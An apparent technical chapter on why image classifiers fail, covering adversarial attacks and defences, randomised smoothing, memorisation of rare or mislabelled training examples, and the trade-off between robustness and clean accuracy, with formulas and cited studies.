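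This is not a new record. The network starts its oscillators at random, and RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness at run time because attacks designed for them often break them. Habibi and colleagues also attacked an ordinary network and tested the resulting images on the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attacker who knows the weights can use those images too, so robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. This black-box attack also beat the white-box one, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of a faulty test. Still, an ordinary network scored 0.31% in the same test, so the result is remarkable for a network that never trained on an adversarial example. But the robustness is delicate, since changing each oscillator's dimension from two to four raised clean accuracy to 92% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%.

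### What larger models and more data buy

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 were just a matter of scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. $B'$ and the floor $E'$ both fall as the generated images become more realistic.

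The formula was useful in the range the researchers could test. It implied that the previous record network was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. A larger training run then reached 73.71%, using over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited training on perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The exact figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate to about a billion times the computation of the largest run in the study. The slow rate of improvement is better supported because the experiments showed it directly.

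To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the altered picture no longer clearly showed its original category. In 39% of these, most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%.

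A limit of 8/255 therefore sometimes lets an attacker change what a small picture shows, and a network should not be marked wrong when its label matches the changed picture. Three labellers, all from the research team, are too few to estimate the share of such images precisely. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people, so the human score of 90.46% does not measure how accurate people would be under an equivalent attack. Even so, the network is much less accurate than people on the valid images.

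More ordinary training data does much less. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images with noise, coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style, without limiting the size of the change. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. On average, it followed

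$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\log_{10}(\text{number of training images})$$

By this formula, increasing the training data about 18,000-fold, from the smallest set to the largest, lowers the attack success rate only from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in weights was associated with a fall of 13.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a tenfold increase in data. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so neither figure isolates the effect of size or data alone. Selecting images carefully may matter more than using many of them. Attacks on the most robust model, DINOv2-G, succeeded 10.3% of the time, and even models trained on about 155 times as much data did not quite match it.

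These attacks did not use the models' gradients, so the study is closer to a test of harmless variations than to AutoAttack. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports results for attacks that search for the worst change. LLaVA-v1.5, a multimodal model whose image encoder is a version of CLIP, answered 0% of questions about attacked images correctly, despite having been trained on hundreds of millions of web images. A version with a lightly adversarially trained encoder answered 23% correctly, and one with adversarial training throughout answered 61% correctly.

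### More computation at run time

Another approach is to let a trained model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues (2025), whose work McDonald and colleagues review, found that longer reasoning greatly reduced the success of many text attacks on language models. It lowered the success rate of image attacks only from 46% to 39%.

McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra computation helps only if training has already prepared the model to interpret the attacked input. They tested three versions of LLaVA on 200 images that an earlier team had altered by up to 16/255 to fool other models. Each version classified the images using 30 options, first directly and then after reasoning in words.

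| Adversarial training | Unaltered images, direct → with reasoning | Attacked images, direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Reasoning made the two adversarially trained versions better at the task in general, helping about as much on attacked images as on unaltered ones. For the undefended version, the attack roughly halved the gain. The differences between versions are small, since the gains under attack were 13, 19 and 22 images. In tests with 1,000 options, reasoning also raised the accuracy of two much larger undefended models on attacked images, one from 27.0% to 27.5% and the other from 13.0% to 18.0%.

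They also ran a white-box attack with a very large perturbation limit of 64/255, and added computation by repeating a correct description of the object in the prompt. Five repetitions raised the average number of steps needed to fool the most robust version from 25 to 63, but only from 6 to 7 for the undefended version. With a smaller limit of 16/255, the lightly trained version also benefited, from 19 steps to 27. This is weaker evidence for a practical defence, because the repeated sentence gave away the answer and an attacker can run more steps. For now, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but not replace it.

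### Randomised smoothing

All the robust accuracies above are upper bounds. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound, and it works with networks too large for most other methods of proof. It turns any classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, which adds random noise to the image many times, runs $f$ on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

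The noise $\eta$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

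where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The formula comes from limiting how quickly an attacker can change these probabilities. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations. The attacker gains most if the boundary between the two answers is flat and the image moves straight towards it. Even then, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ falls by only $r/\sigma$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ rises by the same amount, so the two become equal when $r=R$.

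With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, and the guaranteed radius is $0.25\times4.652$, or about 1.16. At that distance, the worst possible attack brings both probabilities to 50%.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it from samples, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.997. With noise of 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.37. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius to only 2.0 and takes a hundred times as much computation for every image.

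In its standard form, the guarantee also covers only changes up to a certain L2 distance, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads an L2 change of 1.16 evenly can move each value by only about 0.8/255. The usual ImageNet attack of 4/255 per value can reach an L2 distance of 6.1, far outside the guarantee. Stickers and rotations generally fall outside it too.

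An answer can be guaranteed to stay the same and still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same method to find attacked images surrounded by a region in which the smoothed classifier provably gives the wrong answer. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed within a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5.

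Increasing $\sigma$ adds noise, which can give a larger radius but also hides detail that the classifier needs. Huang and colleagues note that defences with guarantees often run slowly or withstand actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks. Smoothing is most useful when a developer needs a guarantee for a particular decision and can run the classifier thousands of times to get it.

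### Whether small changes are the right target

Real attackers need not keep their changes small, so critics doubt that years of work on defending against changes within limits such as 8/255 have made deployed systems safer. Training against one kind of change often gives little protection against another. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images covered with coloured geometric masks, and the resulting robustness carried over to new mask shapes but not to new colours. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test of 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing would give. That result depends on the greatest strength tested, since any network fails once an attacker can erase the object.

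A network can also be robust to small changes without categorizing the world as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which divided two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers drawn from four. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, ten per picture. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made with it.

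The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one matched each person's choice and the average agreement had to be about 50%. This figure is therefore weak evidence against the classifiers, though it does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap applies only to pictures designed to divide robust classifiers, and it may be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

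Defenders of the small-change test reply that it is the easiest case, and that a model that fails it will not pass harder ones. Mądry and colleagues called it a stepping stone towards full resistance. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call it a "prototypical warmup problem" that is still unsolved after a decade. They argue that small-change attacks are a symptom of a much larger fault. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was over 90% confident that it showed an object such as a cat. Many of the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

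The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one category varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. If the images that a network confidently classifies as cats extend in nearly every direction, almost any picture is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had fewer such directions, though even the most robust had far more than real photographs do. This correlation is supported by a simplified geometric model, but it does not prove that the extra directions cause the vulnerability.

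If one attacker can make every change that another can, and more, a network's robust accuracy cannot be higher against the stronger attacker. A network that scores 0% against pixel changes of up to 8/255 must therefore also score 0% against someone who can make those changes or add stickers. This reasoning does not apply when the real attacker cannot make the small pixel changes. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot adjust every pixel in the image from a car's camera, so a network could do badly on RobustBench and still resist stickers. Accuracy against small pixel changes is most relevant where attackers submit digital files, such as uploads to a content filter. For a car's camera, a developer learns more by testing and training with stickers, paint and projected light.

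### Limits on access and monitoring

Developers can make an attack harder to carry out without changing the model, for example by keeping its weights secret. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly under a seven-step attack that used its own weights. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attack used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it used a network trained only on unaltered images, close to the 87.3% accuracy without an attack. Secrecy therefore helps most against an attacker who doesn't know how the developer trained the model.

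An attacker without the weights can still learn from the model's answers. Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries per image, so an attack that needed all of them would take 50 days on a service that allows 100 queries a day, unless the attacker opened more accounts. Returning only the answer, without its probabilities, also gives the attacker less information. A monitoring program can look for long runs of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom send. None of these measures stops an attacker who prepares an image on another model and submits it once.

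Some developers add a detector that flags suspicious images, but an attacker can try to fool both the detector and the classifier. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, so a developer should attack the complete system before relying on a detector. A check that uses a different source of information is harder to defeat with an altered image. For example, a car can compare the speed limit on a sign with the one on its map and slow down when they disagree.

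## Finding which failure lies behind an error

A single training photograph can contribute to all three failures. Suppose only one photograph in the invented road-user classifier's training set shows a recumbent bicycle, and the network fits it only by memorising its label, which is overfitting by the usual definition. If the label is correct, memorising it may help the network recognise the next recumbent bicycle, a rare case. If the label is wrong, the network has learned a wrong answer at that point, and an attacker may be able to move nearby images towards that point. To find out which failure caused an error, the developer has to change the training data or the input and see whether the error goes away.

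### Retraining without an example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for how far a network has memorised a training example $(x_i,y_i)$. It is the chance of getting the example right after training on the full set $S$, minus the chance after training on the same set without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}_i = P_{f\leftarrow S}\,[f(x_i)=y_i]\;-\;P_{f\leftarrow S\setminus i}\,[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

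The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If 98% of networks trained with the recumbent bicycle label it correctly, but only 30% of those trained without it do, its score is the difference, 0.68. A typical cyclist scores close to 0 because the network can learn to label it correctly from the other photographs. An example left out of training is equivalent to a new example from the same source, so the average score equals the expected gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data. Each score therefore measures how much that example contributes to the overfitting gap.

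Removing 50,000 examples one at a time would take millions of training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example was then in the training data of about 70% of the networks and absent for the rest, so the same set of networks could be used to score every example. The paper used 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

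About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. Removing all the images that scored 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. If memorising these images had only done harm, accuracy would have risen.

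Feldman and Zhang also looked for test images that depended on a particular memorised training image. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which including the training image raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended on a single training image. Removing the memorised images in these pairs from the training set cut overall test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

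Some of this benefit is an artefact of the test set. When the effect was larger than 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series, like the bursts in the camera-trap study. But over 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were separate photographs of similar-looking things.

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) estimated each example's effect on itself with a faster method, and found that removing the ImageNet images with the lowest scores hurt a standard network more than removing those with the highest. This is hard to reconcile with Feldman and Zhang's result, although the two studies ranked the images by different methods. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that Feldman's score measures generalisation. If a network fits its whole training set, the probability that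 it labels an example correctly after training on it is close to 1, so the score is roughly the chance of an error when the example is missing. A high score therefore shows that the other examples don't predict the label, which is what a developer needs to know here.

Thousands of training runs are too many for most projects. Scores for two common datasets are free to download from *ImageNet Pre-computed Memorization and Influence Value Estimates*. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), which used the score to study why vision models fail on scientific images, reduced computation by removing only the hardest 5% of training examples. Retraining only the final layer is faster but unreliable. When Feldman and Zhang tried it on CIFAR-100, it was 720 times faster than full retraining but found only 38 memorised images instead of 18,099. The earlier layers had already trained on every image, and most of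 the memorisation had happened there.

### Why low error can require memorisation

Feldman also proved that a model may need to memorise rare examples to reach the lowest possible error. In the simplest version, the data consist of many kinds of case, all cases of one kind have the same label, and the learner does not know in advance how common each kind is. Let $\alpha$ be the frequency of a kind and $n$ the number of training examples. If a model gets $k$ of the kinds that appear once in training wrong, even on the training example itself, then on average

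$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1 k,\qquad \tau_1=\frac{E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. If the model doesn't fit that one example, it will also get future cases of that kind wrong, so $\tau_1$ is the expected rate of those errors. A kind seen once may never recur, or it may make up about one case in $n$. The learner can't tell which from a single example, so it does best on average by fitting every such example.

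Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common kind is proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 17% of new cases belong to kinds the model has never seen. With ten equally common labels, a guess is wrong 90% of the time, so the lowest possible error is about 15% ($0.9\times17\%$). A model that also guesses on the kinds it has seen once adds about 7 percentage points ($0.9\times17\%\times0.47$).

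The argument extends to wrong labels. Fitting the label on a one-off example is the best choice as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, so the most accurate model will also memorise some wrong labels. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the model can learn the right label from the other examples, and fitting the wrong one brings no benefit.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets, and that memorisation can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. In real data, different kinds of case also share features, so a network trained on ordinary bicycles may recognise a recumbent one without having seen one before. In that case, it doesn't need to memorise an example. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization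 Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

A developer can retrain the network without a memorised example and test it on new cases of the same kind. If accuracy on those cases falls, memorising the example was helping the network with the long tail, and a remedy that suppresses such memorisation would do harm. If only the answer on the removed example changes, the network had probably memorised a quirk or a mistake.

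### Telling unusual examples from mislabelled ones

Unusual and mislabelled examples can both have high memorisation scores, but a developer should collect more examples like the unusual ones and correct or remove the mislabelled ones. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) separated the two by giving the network extra views of each image. Cropped and mirrored copies of an unusual horse make the label "horse" easier to learn, because they add evidence that agrees with the other horse images. Copies of a horse labelled "donkey" still look like a horse, so the wrong label stays as hard to learn as before.

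D'souza and colleagues tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the training images had random labels and another 20% were unusual. In one version, the unusual images appeared once and typical ones twice. In another, the unusual images were those whose labels were hardest to predict from the rest of the data. They tracked the probability the network gave each image's assigned label. Without extra views, the probabilities for unusual and mislabelled images overlapped heavily by the end of training. When random crops and mirroring provided extra views of every image, the probabilities rose for the unusual images but stayed low for the mislabelled ones until the network began to memorise those late in training.

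The separation was clearest, and lasted throughout training, when they altered only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities, starting in the fourth epoch. Altering only these images gave the highest test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 4 to 6 points lower than altering every image, so it is better for diagnosis than for training the final model. Random labels are also easier to detect than the mistakes of human labelers, who often confuse similar classes.

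A newer method tracks how long the network disagrees with a label. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that uncertainty alone could not separate difficult medical images from mislabelled ones. However, the network usually came to agree with the labels of difficult images, while it kept disagreeing with wrong labels. They add up the network's uncertainty over all epochs, counting it as positive when the prediction matches the label and negative when it doesn't. A strongly negative total suggests a wrong label. They set the cutoff at the average total for a group of images that they moved to a made-up class.

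Automatic data cleaning can damage the long tail. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that detectors tended to mark examples from minority classes as suspect unless the model's probabilities were first calibrated, meaning adjusted to match how often its predictions are right. A person should therefore check the flagged examples before anyone deletes them.

An apparent error may also come from a wrong test label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and compared the original labels with later human relabelling. All 66 disagreed with the original label on 1,892 images. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of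 a single object. Among the images counted as errors for one standard network, 28% had wrong labels. Checking the label takes little effort, so it should come before any retraining.

### Comparing the nearest error with errors under noise

An attack may find an error that is unlike the network's other mistakes, or it may just be an efficient way of finding a common one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the two by adding random noise to images. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near an image. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each input value causes an error with probability $\mu$, the L2 distance to the nearest error is

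$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a probability to standard deviations on a bell curve. The formula holds because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many input values there are. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.23.

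Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ input values. At $\sigma = 0.1$, this is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. An error rate of 1% under this noise therefore implies that a misclassified input lies about 170 times closer to the ImageNet image than a typical noisy copy does.

Sutton and colleagues rarely fooled a network with random changes, but on CIFAR-10 those changes were at most five times as long as the adversarial perturbation. To cross a flat decision boundary, noise of that length would have to fall about 11 standard deviations from its mean in the direction of the boundary. Ford and colleagues used noise long enough to cause countable errors.

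The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues tested it. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the predicted relationship. Some adversarial examples are therefore the same kind of error that noise causes, found by search, although such noisy images may be rare in use.

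The formula can miss nearer errors. With noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to a photograph of a panda, a network classified the image as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. An attack targeting that label succeeded at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, where the network classified the image as "indri", a kind of lemur.

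Kindermans and Staats (2022) showed in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that adversarial vulnerability can remain when the other two failures have almost disappeared. They trained a network to detect whether a computer-drawn curve crossed itself. A program computed the correct labels, and the network trained on 66 million images without repeats, so it had little opportunity to overfit. It classified 98.75% of new images correctly, but only 12.86% under an attack that was very hard to see. Its ordinary mistakes were mostly on difficult curves, but the attack also worked on easy ones, so the adversarial errors did not come from a tail of difficult cases.

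When Kindermans and Staats restricted the attack to images that the drawing program could have made, accuracy stayed at 94.8% or higher. Training with random noise also removed most of the adversarial errors, as expected from Ford and colleagues' account. These results are consistent with a network that classifies real curves well but has learned little about the altered images around them.

Measuring accuracy under noise also helps to check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had blocked gradient attacks without removing the underlying errors, and none of them improved accuracy under noise. If a defence raises accuracy under attack but not under noise, the developer should suspect that the attack is missing errors that remain. This is not proof, because they also found an adversarially trained digit classifier that really had become more robust to small changes but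 was no more accurate under noise.

### Using attacks to detect overfitting to a test set

A model that has overfitted to the exact images in a test set may do worse on slightly shifted versions of them. But if an adversarial attack chooses the shifts, simply comparing error rates on the original and shifted images would be misleading, because the attack searches for errors and will find some for almost any model. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) gives a way to correct for this search.

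Their attack shifts an image by up to five pixels in each direction. It leaves images that the model already gets wrong where they are. For each of the others, it looks for a shift that causes an error, and takes the one on which the model is most confident in its wrong answer. Each error then counts with the weight

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{1+n(x)}$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of neighbouring images that the attack would turn into $x$. Suppose the model gets one of four equally likely neighbours wrong, and the attack turns the other three into that one. An ordinary test finds an error one time in four. After the attack, every one of the four leads to an error, but each error has a weight of 1/4, so the average is the same.

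If the model is independent of the test set, the weighted error rate should match the ordinary one, apart from chance. If the model has overfitted, the ordinary error rate is too low, and the weighted rate should be higher because it depends partly on images the model has not seen. The method assumes that a slightly shifted image is as likely as the original and has the same label. This rules out datasets such as CIFAR-10, in which the objects are mostly centred.

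The test detected, with 99.9994% confidence, that the model depended on ImageNet's 1.27 million training images. It detected no such dependence on the ImageNet test set, either for one network (p = 0.96) or across 120 retrained copies of another. But it also failed to detect overfitting to the training images when it used samples about the size of the test set, so the negative result is only weak evidence that the networks had not overfit to the test set. The result agrees with the rebuilt ImageNet test but adds little to it, and a developer with only 10,000 test images should not rely on this method to rule out overfitting.

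### How fitting wrong labels creates vulnerability

Overfitting can also cause adversarial vulnerability without lowering clean accuracy much. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved this for data that form tight clusters, each with a single correct label. In a simple case, there are $k$ equally common clusters, no point is more than $\rho$ from the centre of its cluster, and each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. Once the number of training examples reaches

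$$\frac{k}{\eta}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

every cluster contains at least one wrong label, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A model that fits the whole training set gives the wrong answer at each of those points, and every input is within $2\rho$ of one. An attacker who can move inputs that far always succeeds. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and $\delta=0.05$, about 76,000 examples are enough. Clean accuracy can still be close to 100%, because the model needs to be wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves.

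Experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed the same pattern. As Sanyal and colleagues randomised more training labels, errors under attack rose sharply, while errors on unaltered digits rose much more slowly. In a simplified version of the task, attacked images lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's feature space. Attacks succeeded less often early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

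Adversarial training avoided fitting some of the label noise. With 15% of the MNIST labels randomised, ordinary training fitted every training example, while an adversarially trained network got 997 wrong, of which 994 had random labels. However, MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 8,100 of the random labels must have been wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them.

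Benign overfitting can do the same kind of harm. The small weights that store the noise barely affect a typical input, but their effects add up under attack, as in the linear classifier described earlier. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise this way can greatly increase adversarial error even when the true rule is robust.

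Wrong labels are only one cause of adversarial vulnerability, as the experiment with the curves shows, and Sanyal and colleagues say that removing them is not enough to make a network robust. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) found that natural labelling mistakes reduced robustness less than uniformly random ones, so wrong labels may do less harm in practice than in experiments with random labels. To measure their effect on a particular network, a developer can correct the suspect labels, retrain with the same settings and repeat the attack.

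### Diagnosing the invented classifier

The invented classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 96% on fresh photographs. If cyclists at night make up 3% of the fresh photographs instead of 0.5%, that shift alone should lower accuracy to 97.5%, which accounts for half of the fall. The other half would then have to come from something else, such as harder photographs or overfitting to the original test.

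The errors under noise may make the 0% accuracy under attack less surprising. If 1% of noisy copies cause errors at $\sigma=0.1$, the nearest error should be at a distance of about 0.23. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 1/255 moves the image a distance of 1.5. An attacker who can change each value by at most 1/255 can therefore probably reach the error if the direction towards it involves many pixels.

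| Symptom | Test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many different networks get the same photograph wrong | Ask people to label it without showing them the given label | A wrong test label, if they disagree with it |
| 40% accuracy on cyclists at night | Add more such photographs, retrain and test on new ones | Too few examples, if accuracy rises |
| 96% accuracy on fresh photographs | Reweight them so that cyclists at night make up 0.5% again | A shift towards rare cases, if accuracy returns to 99%; two causes, if it rises only part of the way |
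| Accuracy still below 99% after reweighting | Retrain on a new split of the old photographs | Overfitting to the original test, if accuracy on the newly held-out photographs is also lower; otherwise probably harder photographs |
| The network recognises only recumbent bicycles that resemble one training photograph | Retrain without that photograph and test on new recumbent bicycles | Two causes, a rare case and memorisation of its only example, if the network now misses those too |
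| 0% accuracy under attack | Compare the nearest error with the distance predicted from noise | Ordinary errors found by search, if the distances are similar |
| Attacked images have features close to those of mislabelled training photographs | Correct the labels, retrain and attack again | Two causes, overfitting to wrong labels and adversarial vulnerability, if the attack now needs larger changes |
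| Slight darkening makes the network miss cyclists it had recognised | Test on real photographs taken at dusk | Two causes, a rare case and sensitivity to small changes, if it misses those cyclists too |

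## When the remedy for one failure worsens another

Adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. It also overfits more easily than ordinary training and protects some classes much better than others. Limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy on rare cases, but a network can overfit those cases if training emphasises them.

### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

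RobustBench lists the clean accuracy of each defended model, but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have given. In VanillaBench, Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 defended models. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to three kinds of ordinary model.

| Benchmark and limit | Defended models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar design | Against the same design only |
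|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary models often have newer designs and better training recipes, so the first comparison overstates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. It is still the right comparison for a developer who can choose any model. Comparing models of the same design comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but for 94 models Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary model of exactly the same design and used a related design instead.

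One of these substitutions seems to use a CIFAR-10 accuracy for a CIFAR-100 model. Bunzel lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its substitute. That puts the substitute at 95.34%, which is its accuracy on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, a network of the same family, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average loss of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is therefore probably too high. The figure of 14.0 avoids this problem but covers only 10 models.

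About a quarter of the defended models in the largest group used additional training data, which can make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. The loss has also shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average defended model was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary model in 2019 and under 14 points less accurate in 2024.

Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by $g$ points and raises accuracy under attack from 0% to $r$%. If all errors do equal harm, the defended model is better only when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

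$$\frac{g}{g+r}$$

With the CIFAR-10 averages of 7.6 and 53.4, this share is about 12%. It falls to 1.4% if an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Bunzel cites a theoretical argument by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues that the conflict can be inherent in the data (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, 2019). For example, suppose ear shape correctly distinguishes dogs from cats in 95% of photographs, and an attacker cannot change it. Thousands of faint textures together distinguish them almost perfectly, but the attacker can reverse all of these textures, so that a dog's look exactly like a cat's.

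In ordinary photographs, the ears and the textures disagree 5% of the time, and the textures are then right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford errors on at most a fifth of these photographs, so it must usually follow the textures. But the attacker can create the same disagreement in the 95% of photographs where the ears are right. The classifier again follows the textures in at least four fifths of them, so its robust accuracy is at most $0.95\times0.2$, or 19%. A classifier that used only the ears would score 95% with or without an attack. In general, if the robust feature is right with probability $p$ and clean accuracy is $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most

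$$\delta\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

More data would not change this limit, because it follows from the source of the photographs. But nobody knows how much of the loss on real benchmarks this limit causes. People still recognise most attacked CIFAR-10 images, so the visible shapes must contain more information than current robust networks use.

Some of the loss comes from having too little data, and more data can reduce that part. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, even for very simple data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites several later results that agree.

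Suppose each input has 10,000 values, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier can use a single labelled example as its weights. Each weight is very inaccurate, but the errors mostly cancel, and the classifier gets over 99.9% of new inputs right. An attacker who changes each value by 0.5 can make the errors add up instead, which lowers accuracy to almost 0%. If the classifier averages 25 examples, its weights are accurate enough to get over 99.9% right under the same attack. In this case the same classifier is best with and without an attack, so enough data removes the conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness.

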